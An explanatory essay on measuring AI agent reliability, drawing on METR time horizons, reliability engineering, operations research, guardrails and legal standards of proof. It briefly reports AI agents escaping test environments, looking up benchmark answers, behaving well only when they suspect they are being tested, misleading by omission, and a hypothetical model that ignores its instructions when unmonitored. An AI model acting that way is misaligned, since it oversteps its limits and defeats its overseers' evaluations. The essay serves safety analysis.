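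There is good evidence that METR's tasks differ in this way. GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six runs per task, so if each run were a coin toss, GPT-5 would succeed every time on only about 2 per cent of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. When an AI attempted a task repeatedly, every run had the same result 83 per cent of the time. That figure would have been about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent and success had depended only on the task's length.

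They also found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. This is much more likely to reflect which tasks METR happened to include at each length than a change in the hazard rate. If the hazard rate explained it, agents would almost never fail between the second minute and the thirtieth, and then would start failing again.

The difference matters to anyone using an agent. If each run on a two-hour task had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 97 per cent of the time. But judging by GPT-5's record, it would probably fail about a third of the tasks however often it tried. If the hazard falls during any given run, a supervisor could reasonably relax after the first few hours. If it falls only because the suite mixes easy and hard tasks, the fourth hour of a hard task is as risky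 as the first.

Experiments that record errors step by step could separate the two explanations, and the few results so far don't support a falling hazard. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous AI, describes experiments in which researchers gave models the necessary knowledge and a plan, then watched them carry it out. In models that answered without reasoning first, earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. A version of Qwen3 that did reason first was still fairly accurate at the hundredth turn. These models got worse or held steady as they went on, though an error at one step doesn't always mean a failed task, since an agent may recover.

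### Why the 99 per cent horizon is unknown

The curves in the first table agree fairly well at 15 minutes, where METR has plenty of data, but their 99 per cent horizons range from 3 to 52 seconds. In Hamilton's own fits, the Weibull curve's 99 per cent horizon was a twentieth of the log-logistic curve's. Ord concluded that these horizons are "deeply uncertain". The human value of k shows how far the formula is being extrapolated. With a k of 0.37, a person with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour would reach 99 per cent only on tasks that take about a twenty-fifth of a second.

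More testing at short lengths would help, but METR gives several reasons for not attempting it. It would need many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and time. By the usual calculation for rare failures, showing 99 per cent reliability takes about 300 successes in a row. Each success would have to be on a different task, because repeated runs of one task tend to have the same result, and METR's older suite had only 228 tasks of all lengths. The scoring would also have to be nearly perfect. If 2 per cent of the tasks were broken, a flawless agent would score 98 per cent and would appear to have no 99 per cent horizon.

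The human times are uncertain too. METR had no usable timings for 29 per cent of those 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed much less, by under 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

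METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at about the same pace as the 50 and 80 per cent horizons. That may well be right, but it doesn't settle their starting point. Going from 3 seconds to 52 takes about four doublings, or 16 months at the recent pace and more than two years at the older one. A company that needs an agent to process refunds correctly 99 times in 100 would do better to check a few hundred randomly chosen refunds than to rely on any of these curves.

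## Adapting a whole reliability programme to AI systems

Before a reliability engineer can fit a curve to failures, someone has to decide what counts as a failure, and then make sure that people record both the failures and how much the product was used.

Engineers at a company that makes lifts might count a failure whenever a lift stops between floors, or more than a centimetre above or below the landing, which could make somebody stumble. They state the operating envelope, such as up to eight passengers in a heated building. They run the doors through hundreds of thousands of cycles in a hot, dusty room to expose weaknesses early. Once customers are using the lifts, the engineers log every breakdown, trace its cause, change a part or the maintenance schedule, and check whether breakdowns become rarer.

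That last check needs a measure of exposure, meaning how many chances a failure had to happen. If a hospital's lift broke down 12 times in 600,000 journeys last year, and the lift in a block of flats broke down 6 times in 60,000, the hospital's lift had more breakdowns but a lower rate, at 2 per 100,000 journeys compared with 10.

In 2026 two groups of researchers tried to bring this whole programme to AI, instead of a single formula.

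### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can yet apply this definition to AI agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so "failure" is ambiguous, and nobody can list in advance the web pages, tools and instructions the agent will encounter.

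The Princeton team therefore looked for what engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car making, railways and process control all demand of a reliable system. They found four things:

- **Consistency:** it behaves the same way when someone repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** it keeps working when conditions change.
- **Predictability:** its confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety:** its failures do limited harm.

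The team released a preprint in February, and the final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files. They also attempted 26 of the 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench, as the other 24 contain errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail a fifth of the time, changed date formats and field names, and asked the agents how confident they were. Another AI model judged whether the agents had broken rules and how seriously.

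For consistency of outcome, if p is the share of runs on which an agent succeeds at a task, its score on that task is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40 scores 1. An agent with a 60 per cent chance on every task succeeds just as often overall, but its score would approach 0.04 over many runs. The first agent is much easier to use safely, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. With only five runs, however, chance would raise the second agent's average score to about 0.23.

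The preprint's formula mistakenly gave a score of 0 to any task on which the five runs disagreed at all. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper*, a summary of the preprint, therefore reports outcome consistency of only 30 to 75 per cent. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which uses the corrected formula and includes newer models, the scores range from 0.55 to 0.87.

The main finding is that two years of rapid progress in ability brought only small gains in reliability. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 17 to 80 per cent, while overall reliability, the average of the first three dimensions, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Agents usually coped with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed.

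Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how the scores work. Robustness was already between 0.84 and 0.99, so it had little room to improve. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, presumably because it failed most tasks every time. Rabanser and his co-authors concede that if the linear trend in their results continued, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt this will happen, because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be as hard as going from 90 to 99.

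### Whether a language model should be deterministic

In flight software, consistency means determinism, that is, the same input always produces the same output. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that the certification standard for aviation software depends on determinism. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and repeat tests to confirm the result. However, nobody can identify which weights in a neural network fulfil a given requirement.

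Language models normally choose each word partly at random. Developers can switch this off and always take the most likely word, but the output may still vary. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe in which "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 as the next word and "butter" 0.499. Computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on which other customers' requests the server is handling at the same time. A tiny rounding difference can make "butter" the more likely word, which can change the rest of the text. Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, have shown how to remove this variation, though the model then runs somewhat more slowly.

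Joshi and colleagues think identical output is the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a stable distribution, in which the frequency of each kind of answer stays the same, and from stable meaning, in which the wording may change but the decision doesn't. They warn that testing a model once per prompt, with randomness turned off, hides harmful answers that the model gives only occasionally.

If a company also switches the randomness off for its customers, those occasional answers to that exact prompt disappear. But a customer who words the request differently may still get one. A safe answer to one prompt proves little about a similar prompt, whereas an airline's engineers can say which range of inputs a test of flight software covers. Measuring a language model's failure rate requires only a stable distribution, while a refund agent's answers must be stable in meaning so that two customers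 with the same claim get the same decision. Identical output still helps investigators replay an incident.

### What each method has to mean for AI

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, go through the classical methods and say what engineers must reinterpret in each. Applied to the lift and to an AI agent, their main points are these:

| Part of the programme | Lift | AI agent |
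|---|---|---|
| Failure | Stops between floors | Gives a wrong result, or reaches a right one through unsound reasoning or an unauthorised action |
| Operating envelope | Load and temperature | Users, inputs, tools and expected attacks |
| Exposure | Journeys | Task-hours or tool calls |
| Stress test | Heat, dust and constant use | Reworded requests, broken tools, corrupted memory and planted instructions |
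| Repair | A new part | Retraining, a new policy or narrower permissions |
| Evidence expires when | Someone modifies the lift | The model, its documents or its tools change |

The adaptation is rigorous, but two of the redefined terms cause problems. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when an agent notices that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the task to a person. This is sensible, but an agent that handed over every task would then never fail, so its owner also has to record how often it hands tasks over.

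Repair is harder to adapt to AI systems. Replacing a lift's door motor doesn't change its brakes, so engineers can concentrate on testing the doors. Retraining an agent to calculate refunds correctly might also change how it checks a customer's identity. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting whatever a change affects, but nobody can be sure what retraining has affected. Narrowing an agent's permissions is closer to a mechanical repair, because engineers can see exactly what they changed.

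Unlike a lift, an agent can also leave its operating envelope by its own actions. In several cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, AI agents broke out of their test environments, or used network connections that the testers had left open, and affected real systems. The testers had often reduced the usual safeguards. Pan and colleagues treat these incidents as reliability failures because the agents were operating outside the envelope specified for the test. They conclude that instructions and training are not enough to keep an agent inside that envelope. Engineers also need to block network access by default, list the permitted targets, and install a shutdown switch.

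### Four fleets of self-driving cars

Pan and colleagues illustrate the programme with 479 disengagements, occasions on which a car left self-driving mode, during tests on California's public roads. The records run from December 2017 to November 2019 and cover four companies. For each company, the researchers fitted this formula, in which t is the month:

expected disengagements in a month = miles driven × e^(α + βt)

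The slope β shows how the rate per mile changes. A slope of −0.021 means the rate falls by about 2 per cent a month.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Slope β | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles and Zoox's fewer than 100,000.

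Waymo's rate also seems to improve, by nearly 40 per cent over the two years if the slope is right. Whether this is believable depends on the standard error, which measures how far chance alone might move the estimate. The simplest calculation assumes that disengagements happen independently and follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance of a count equals its average. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month, so most months should fall within about three (the square root of nine) of the expected number.

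The actual counts had about twice the expected variance. Statisticians call this overdispersion, and it arises when events cluster, for example because a company sends its cars along a difficult route for a few weeks. Clustered disengagements can share a cause, so an engineer learns less from them than from separate ones. With twice the variance, Waymo's 224 disengagements provide only about as much information as 110 independent ones.

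To correct for this, Pan and colleagues multiply the standard error by the square root of the extra variance:

0.011 × √2.03 ≈ 0.016

Before the correction, Waymo's slope was 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of about 2. Afterwards it was 1.3, which chance could easily produce. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI still hold after the correction. The researchers advise monitoring Waymo for longer before reporting progress.

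Pan and colleagues chose these historical data to illustrate the method, and the data can't be used to judge how safe any company's cars are today. A disengagement isn't a crash, and whether one happens often depends on the driver. Cautious drivers take over more often, and a dangerous manoeuvre goes unrecorded if the driver doesn't intervene.

The table also does not rank the companies by safety. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that California did not intend these reports for comparing companies, which chose their own vehicles and routes. Following one company over time is fairer, but a company that moved its tests to quieter streets would appear to improve even if its vehicles were no safer. California has since changed its reporting rules, which makes comparisons with later years even harder.

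### Incidents without exposure

Most AI products have no equivalent of a mileage record. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55 per cent. The figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Incidents per use fell by 22 per cent if people used AI twice as much in 2025, but rose by 24 per cent if use grew by only a quarter.

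Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, add that a count depends on how readily people notice and report incidents. Atherton (2026) describes 148 incidents added to the database between May and July, and says that some came from working through older reporting. One cluster came from a collection of reports from Kosovo.

A single entry may also cover many events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person. The 12 entries for 2025 represented somewhere between 10,000 and 110,000 conversations, because some summarised many cases.

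Their remedy is to estimate harm and exposure separately, compare how fast each is growing, and give no answer when the plausible range for either spans more than a factor of 100. Pan and colleagues are stricter with incident reports that lack exposure data, and use them only to classify causes. Even without a rate, such reports can usefully show that an agent can delete a company's database.

### Reliable systems that do harm

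Reliability and safety are different properties. A lift that stays still whenever it detects the slightest brake fault is safe but unreliable, while an agent that sends customers' records to a stranger every time it gets a certain request is consistent but dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its users want. Their safety dimension covers only the harm an agent does when it breaks the rules of an ordinary task, and they leave deliberate attacks and the agent's values out of the study.

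Even within that scope, a single score can hide what matters. They calculate it as:

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity)

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, and the worst kind has a severity of 1. An agent that commits a minor violation on 4 per cent of tasks therefore has the same safety score, 0.99, as an agent that commits the worst kind on 1 per cent. A business could tolerate the first agent but probably not the second. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average because averaging hides rare disasters. For the same reason, a buyer should ask for the frequency and severity of violations separately.

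Reliability statistics also assume that a system fails at least as often in testing as in use. While checking their GAIA tests, the Princeton researchers found that agents had visited websites that hosted the answers. Some file names had also revealed which benchmark the agents were taking. The researchers blocked these routes, but a less careful evaluator would have counted looked-up answers as evidence of ability. More tests would not help if a model behaved well only when it suspected it was being tested. Monitoring real use would help more, as would limits on the model's actions that hold whatever it intends.

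Evidence of reliability also goes out of date sooner when a system updates itself. By the usual calculation for rare failures, 3,000 task-hours without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per 1,000 task-hours. If the agent changes itself every 500 task-hours, at most 500 of those hours come from the current version, and the limit rises to 6 per 1,000. Pan and colleagues propose treating each lasting update as a repair, with its own version number, independent tests, and a comparison of failure rates before and after. A person would have to approve any important change. This could work for a company that runs 3,000 copies of one version, since together they gather 3,000 task-hours in an hour. If each copy learns separately from its own customer, there are soon 3,000 different versions, and each has only its own hours as evidence.

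## Operations research: planning for the worst case

Reliability statistics describe how often a system has failed so far. Operations research is the mathematics of choosing what to do within limits such as money, space and time. One branch of it is about finding plans that still work if conditions turn out worse than the records suggest.

An operations researcher writes down the possible decisions, the constraints on them, and an objective to maximise or minimise. Suppose a shop has room for 100 pallets and $6,000 to spend. A pallet of heaters costs $100 and earns a profit of $30, while a pallet of fans costs $50 and earns $20. Filling the shop with fans earns $2,000, and spending all the money on heaters earns $1,800. If the shop sells everything at the expected profit, the best plan is 20 pallets of heaters and 80 of fans, which uses all the space and money and earns $2,200.

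Operations research dates from the Second World War, when scientists worked on military problems such as where to send forces to search for submarines. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) credits a breakthrough in that search to B. O. Koopman, a mathematical physicist who derived laws of search from physical principles. Direct observation later confirmed the laws.

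### Rocket engineers study crime

In the 1960s governments began applying these methods to social problems, often as "systems analysis". This was a looser approach that covered longer periods and less obvious goals. California hired aerospace companies to study crime, waste, mass transport and information storage, and later social welfare. The governor suggested that the expertise being used to put a man on the moon might also help people get to work on time.

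Ida Hoos, a sociologist at Berkeley, followed the California studies. In *A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems* (1967), she set out what a complete mathematical model requires. The modeller must correctly predict the situations in which people will act and the states the system can be in, and must be able to solve the resulting model mathematically. She thought designers of missiles and rockets could meet these conditions, but analysts of social affairs could not.

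A year later, Hoos gave three reasons in *Systems Analysis as a Technique for Solving Social Problems* (1968). People disagree about what a social system is for, so a welfare system looks different to an administrator, a recipient and a politician. Nobody finishes solving a problem like health or transport, so the analyst's choice of where to start and stop is arbitrary. And no answer is simply right or wrong. Analysts therefore tended to concentrate on the few things they could count, which could lead to irrelevant results.

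Hoos wrote as a polemicist, and she reported what she saw of the contracts without measuring whether the studies did better or worse than ordinary planning. But Quade, a leading practitioner, described the conditions in much the same way. In the RAND paper *The Systems Approach and Public Policy* (1969), he attributed the method's successes in commerce, industry and defence to limited goals, centralised authority and an underlying design that analysts could model. He thought the approach needed reform before it would be useful in government.

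### The fire stations of New York

RAND, a think tank that grew out of wartime research for the US air force, had meanwhile gone to work for New York City. Fire alarms there nearly doubled between 1963 and 1968, from 116,000 to 227,000 a year, while the fire department's resources hardly grew. RAND's researchers slept in firehouses, rode to fires and spent months cleaning up the department's data. They built a detailed simulation, but many of their most useful analyses rested on a simple formula:

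average travel time ≈ k × √(area ÷ number of available companies)

Here k is a constant that depends on how fast the engines travel. A company (an engine or ladder truck with its crew) is available when it isn't busy. Losing one available company lengthens the average journey by about 3 per cent in a district that has 16, but by 15 per cent in a district of the same size that has only 4. A planner who wants to keep journeys short will therefore close companies where they are densest.

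In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and moved seven others, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*. A budget crisis led to more closures, and by 1978 the city had closed 24 locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies. Green and Kolesar, who both worked on the city's emergency models, say that the planners used the formula to find the cuts that would do the least harm. It also helped the city defeat lawsuits from the firefighters' union and the affected neighbourhoods.

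The models' fiercest critics were the epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), an excerpt from their 1998 book, they argue that dense districts had many fire companies because they had many large fires. They also object that the planners averaged over large, mixed areas, and that RAND timed the journeys of 15 fire units, 11 of them in Lower Manhattan. The objection about travel times is weaker, since Green and Kolesar report that researchers later confirmed the travel-time model in other cities.

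The weakest assumption was that travel time was a good measure of protection. The models counted only the time taken to reach the alarm box, but by the Wallaces' account it could take another two to ten minutes to get water on the fire, with the longest delays in crowded tenements. Two districts with equal travel times could therefore have very different chances of saving a building. RAND's own staff had seen this problem. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discussed using internal measures as substitutes for the outcomes that matter. According to the Wallaces, Edward Ignall later proposed comparing the department's damage records with the distances travelled to find out how much difference a minute made, but the closures went ahead without an answer.

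The planners also based the pattern of alarms on past records. If slower responses let fires gut more buildings, and the empty buildings then caught fire too, closing fire companies would raise the number of alarms. The Wallaces believe this happened and that the cuts set off an epidemic of fires.

Other historians blame landlords. Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx* (2026) reviews a book by Bench Ansfield, who argues that owners burned their buildings to collect on government-backed insurance worth far more than the buildings. Public housing, which nobody could profit from burning, hardly suffered. *The Bronx Is Burning* (Ellen, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) compares states with and without such insurance schemes and finds that the schemes led owners to stop investing in housing. The closures probably made the disaster worse, but the formula was not the only cause.

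Green and Kolesar later documented the failure of a related RAND model, which allocated police patrol cars. It assumed that each call needed one car, although more than 30 per cent of New York's calls needed several. Analysts corrected for this by raising the number of calls in the model, which worked well enough while cars were plentiful. After the city cut the force in the late 1970s, cars were short and accurate forecasts mattered most, but the police department found that the model significantly underestimated delays. Linda Green then built a version that represented calls needing several cars, and RAND distributed it to 46 police departments.

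### Letting an adversary choose the odds

Suppose a warehouse manager can choose between two plans. Plan A keeps spare stock and always costs $1,000 a week. Plan B keeps none, so it costs nothing in a normal week and $50,000 in a week when orders surge. The records cover 100 weeks and contain one surge. If the chance of a surge is 1 per cent, plan B costs an average of 0.01 × $50,000 = $500 a week, which is less than plan A.

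But one surge in 100 weeks is weak evidence, and next year may not resemble last year. The manager could instead imagine an adversary who sees the plan and then sets the chance of a surge anywhere up to 5 per cent. The adversary would choose 5 per cent against plan B, giving it an average cost of 2.5. Plan A costs 1 whatever the adversary does, so it is now the better choice.

This is distributionally robust optimisation, and its general formula is:

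min over θ of [ max over P in 𝒜(P₀) of E[C(θ, x)] ]

- θ is the decision, here plan A or plan B.
- x is what happens, here a normal week or a surge.
- C(θ, x) is the cost of that decision when x happens.
- P₀ is the nominal distribution, the planner's best estimate of how likely each x is.
- 𝒜(P₀) is the ambiguity set, the collection of distributions near P₀ that the planner wants to guard against.
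- E is the average cost when x follows the distribution P.

The planner finds each decision's highest average cost across the distributions in the ambiguity set, then picks the decision for which that cost is lowest. If the set contains only P₀, this is ordinary planning for the average case.

If the true chance of a surge is 1 per cent, a manager who plans for the worst case pays twice as much as necessary. The two plans cost the same at 2 per cent, so the choice depends only on whether the ambiguity set extends beyond that point. The manager has to decide how large the set should be before using the formula, so the formula can't be used to determine its size.

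The adversary is also limited to events the planner has described. If a flood would cost 500 under either plan, but the model contains only normal weeks and surges, both plans are far more dangerous than the model shows, however likely the adversary makes a surge. Some ambiguity sets extend beyond the recorded cases. A Wasserstein set limits how much probability the adversary can move and how far, so it can include a week with 700 orders when the busiest on record had 600. It still can't include a flood if the model describes a week only by its number of orders.

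### Assured autonomy

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, December 2025, revised May 2026) proposes this formula as part of a design for AI systems that run supply chains, hospitals and power grids. Its premise is that the more an AI system does by itself, the more formal structure it needs around it, because instructions in a prompt cannot be enforced.

They illustrate the design with a factory that supplies a distribution centre. A generative model first produces possible futures, each a sequence of customer demand, delivery times and factory capacity. They favour flow-based models, which start from a random point and then follow a fixed rule:

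dX/dt = v(X, t)

X is the evolving scenario, and the learned function v determines how it changes at each moment. Only the starting point is random, so an auditor who knows it can reproduce the scenario. A typical image generator, by contrast, adds randomness at many steps.

The second element is a set of hard constraints. The factory can't exceed its capacity or ship goods it doesn't have, so an order that requires either can't be carried out, however sensible it sounds. Dai and colleagues distinguish such structural constraints from semantic ones, which concern what an output means or whether people like it.

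The next step is stress testing, in which an adversary looks for the distribution of demand, delays and breakdowns that hurts the chosen ordering policy most. Dai and colleagues recommend using past periods of stress to set the size of the ambiguity set. They also want companies to report costs in both normal and worst-case conditions, so that managers and regulators can see how much the caution costs.

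Finally, the system needs rules for when to stop using its own decisions. Software monitors signals such as late deliveries or orders that swing more widely than customer demand. If a signal crosses its threshold, the system falls back on a simple conventional rule that tops stock up to a fixed level. If the trouble persists, a named person has to authorise further orders. Dai and colleagues want these rules in place before anyone gives the system authority to act. They would not rely on a second AI model as the check, because it often misses the same problems.

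The paper acknowledges that it is conceptual and reports no experiments of its own. It presents flow-based models as a design pattern and does not claim that they perform better. It warns that determinism alone does not guarantee safety and can spread a mistake faster. If someone enters a factory's capacity as 1,000 units instead of 100, a deterministic system will make the same impossible plan every time, at every site that uses the figure. An auditor could trace the error easily, but only after someone noticed it.

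### Where the conditions hold

The method has four main conditions of use, and they are much easier to meet in some settings than in others:

| Condition of use | Warehouse | Power grid | General agent told not to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can write down the cost | Storage and late orders | Fuel and blackouts | Depends on who was misled and what they did next |
| Someone can state the constraints formally | Shipments never exceed stock | Supply equals demand, and lines stay within their limits | No accepted formula for a false impression |
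| Data support a nominal distribution | Sales records | Weather and equipment records | Users and tasks change after release |
| Past periods of stress exist | Holiday rushes and port closures | Storms and heatwaves | Few known cases, many of them from tests |

Worst-case planning fits power grids best because their operators already use it. Planners check that the network would survive the loss of one component, let operators make permitted adjustments, and then check that it would survive the loss of another. An AI system's recommendations for how much power each station should produce can go through the same checks before anyone acts on them.

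A company could try to turn "do not deceive" into a formal constraint by forbidding its purchasing agent to state any figure that isn't in the company's database. Software can enforce that rule, but the agent could still mislead a manager by truthfully saying that a supplier delivered on time last month and omitting that it was late in each of the five months before. Compliance with the rule would therefore be a poor measure of honesty, just as travel time was a poor measure of fire protection.

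The formula also assumes that planners get the decision they choose. A manager who picks plan A gets spare stock, but a developer who trains a model to be honest has chosen only a training method and can't be sure what behaviour will result. In Dai and colleagues' design, the adversary represents nature, attackers or changing conditions, and the system's own controller is on the planner's side.

Constraints can still limit the damage a deceptive agent does. The warehouse could cap every order at 500 units and take its stock counts from the scanners instead of the agent. If the agent lied about the stock, the cap would still hold and the monitoring software would have the true count. This works because the company has given the agent a narrow job. Reliability engineers set a similar limit when they state an operating envelope before quoting a failure rate. An agent with open access to email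 and the web could cause harm in too many ways for anyone to cap them all.

### A guardrail that steers

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Pandya, Bland and colleagues tested a related method borrowed from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines such as aircraft and robots on course. Most AI guardrails block an output that looks dangerous, but a car heading for an obstacle can crash while its AI driver refuses to act. Pandya and colleagues wanted a guardrail that would also take over and steer.

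They start by defining failure in terms of outcomes, such as a collision, and a margin ℓ that measures how far the current state is from failure. The safety value of a state s is:

V(s) = max over policies of [ min over time of ℓ ]

The best available policy maximises the smallest future margin. If V is negative, even that policy ends in failure. A car two metres from a wall at full speed still has a positive margin, but its V is negative because no steering can prevent the crash. The safe set contains every state from which at least one policy avoids failure.

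The guardrail has a monitor, which estimates whether a proposed action would leave the safe set, and a fallback policy, which replaces the action if it would. Engineers normally calculate both from a machine's position and speed. Pandya and colleagues instead trained a small language model to learn both from written descriptions of the scene, using the outcomes of many simulated runs. They call the result ReGuard.

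In the driving test, a car moved at constant speed past obstacles, and the model could steer left, steer right or go straight. For comparison, the researchers trained a guardrail that received the car's exact position and heading.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Given the exact position and heading | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, given text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
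| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, given text | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, given text | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the guardrail that had exact information, which is good evidence that a safety filter can work from text. The comparison with the two GPT models is weaker evidence, because neither was trained for the task and both are well behind the best models of late 2026.

ReGuard's monitor overestimated how well its fallback policy could prevent failures. When a proposed action led to a failure that the fallback couldn't prevent, the monitor detected the danger only 56 per cent of the time. The underlying theory can account for uncertainty by considering every state the world might be in, but Pandya and colleagues simplified it by using a single estimate of the state. The filter therefore plans ahead for danger, but not for the worst case in the way Dai and colleagues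 propose.

The researchers also used ReGuard to monitor three other language models, intervening only when its monitor predicted trouble. ReGuard raised their success rates more than any other guardrail tested. A guardrail that stopped the car had fewer failures, but only because the simulation ended before the crash. Adding a recovery policy to that guardrail barely helped, since its monitor predicted only one step ahead and usually detected the danger too late.

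In the shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. One cart held seven items worth $469.89, so the agent had to remove five and leave two that together cost less than $50. An unprotected Llama model removed five items but left one that cost $101.99, while ReGuard removed the right five. Across eight different carts, ReGuard succeeded with seven and the Llama model with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without any safety training for the task. Eight carts are too few to show much about reliability.

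In a third test, ReGuard acted as a passenger giving spoken-style advice to a driver, which was another language model. The researchers supplied the correct steering action, so ReGuard only had to phrase it persuasively. With its help, the driver's failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the rate fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent.

Pandya and colleagues borrow the filter rigorously. They state what it requires, replace the physical measurements that a language model lacks, and measure the resulting loss in performance. They acknowledge that the method depends on a simulator that reliably detects when something has gone wrong, and that each guardrail is trained for one fixed definition of safety. A shopping simulator can calculate the margin exactly by subtracting the cart total from the budget. Training a guardrail against deception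 in the same way would require a simulator that tracks what each simulated person comes to believe, and simulated people who are about as easy to fool as real ones.

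## The legal standard of proof: safe beyond a reasonable doubt

Someone has to decide whether the evidence about a model is strong enough to justify releasing it. Courts make similar decisions, and some AI safety advocates have borrowed their strictest standard, saying that developers should have to prove a model safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Who has to prove it, and how strongly

The phrase combines two legal ideas. The party with the burden of proof has to establish a claim, and loses if it can't. The standard of proof is how strongly that party must establish it.

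Suppose a tenant sues to recover a $900 deposit, and the evidence about the state of the flat is evenly balanced. The landlord keeps the money if the tenant has the burden of proof, but if the law makes landlords justify whatever they keep, the tenant wins on the same evidence and under the same standard.

American courts mostly use three standards of proof. The lowest, a preponderance of the evidence, requires that a claim be more likely true than false. The middle standard is clear and convincing evidence, and the highest is proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In *Addington v. Texas*, Chief Justice Warren Burger (1979) described the standards as ways of allocating the risk of error. Private parties in a dispute over money share that risk about equally, because society has little interest in which of them wins. In a criminal trial, society takes on almost all of the risk. The middle standard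 covers cases such as fraud and deportation, in which people can lose more than money.

The choice of standard can decide a case. In 1967 a New York judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge admitted that the evidence might not prove this beyond a reasonable doubt, but state law required only a preponderance of the evidence, and the boy faced up to six years in a training school. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in *In re Winship*. Justice William Brennan (1970) held that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact that makes up a crime, even when the accused is a child. Justice John Harlan agreed and added that the choice of standard should reflect how bad each kind of mistake would be.

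### The standard reaches AI

By 2023 outside evaluators were testing models for dangerous abilities, and some people thought a company should be free to release any model the evaluators found nothing wrong with. A contributor to an AI safety forum objected that this put the burden of proof on the wrong side, since a model counted as safe whenever the evaluators failed to prove it dangerous. The contributor argued that developers should instead have to give a government body evidence of safety to review, as drug companies do with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The contributor suggested that a nearly complete understanding of how a model makes decisions might remove reasonable doubt, but conceded that nobody had a concrete answer yet.

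Several readers accepted the burden of proof but questioned the standard. One preferred the term "burden of evidence", because in practice a developer would report that it had spent a certain amount of effort attacking the model and found no problems. Another worried that strict rules would hold back a responsible company and let a reckless one overtake it. A less sympathetic reader thought the proposal amounted to a ban on AI development, since nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like.

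They also disagreed about which regulator to copy. One reader pointed out that the FDA has kept safe and effective medicines off the market, and suggested aviation instead. Another replied that aviation regulators have an easier job, because too much caution about aircraft mostly costs money, whereas people can die if the FDA approves a bad drug or delays a good one. This reader said AI regulators will face the same dilemma as the FDA.

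*Affirmative safety* (2024) keeps the burden of proof on developers but replaces the courtroom standard with numerical limits. Regulators would set a limit for each category of risk, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock. The evidence could come from a model's outputs, internal workings and training, and from the company's security and emergency planning. For example, a developer might train two models that give identical answers, one of which would ignore its instructions when its inputs suggested that nobody was monitoring it. The developer would then have to show that its tools for examining a model's internals can tell the two apart.

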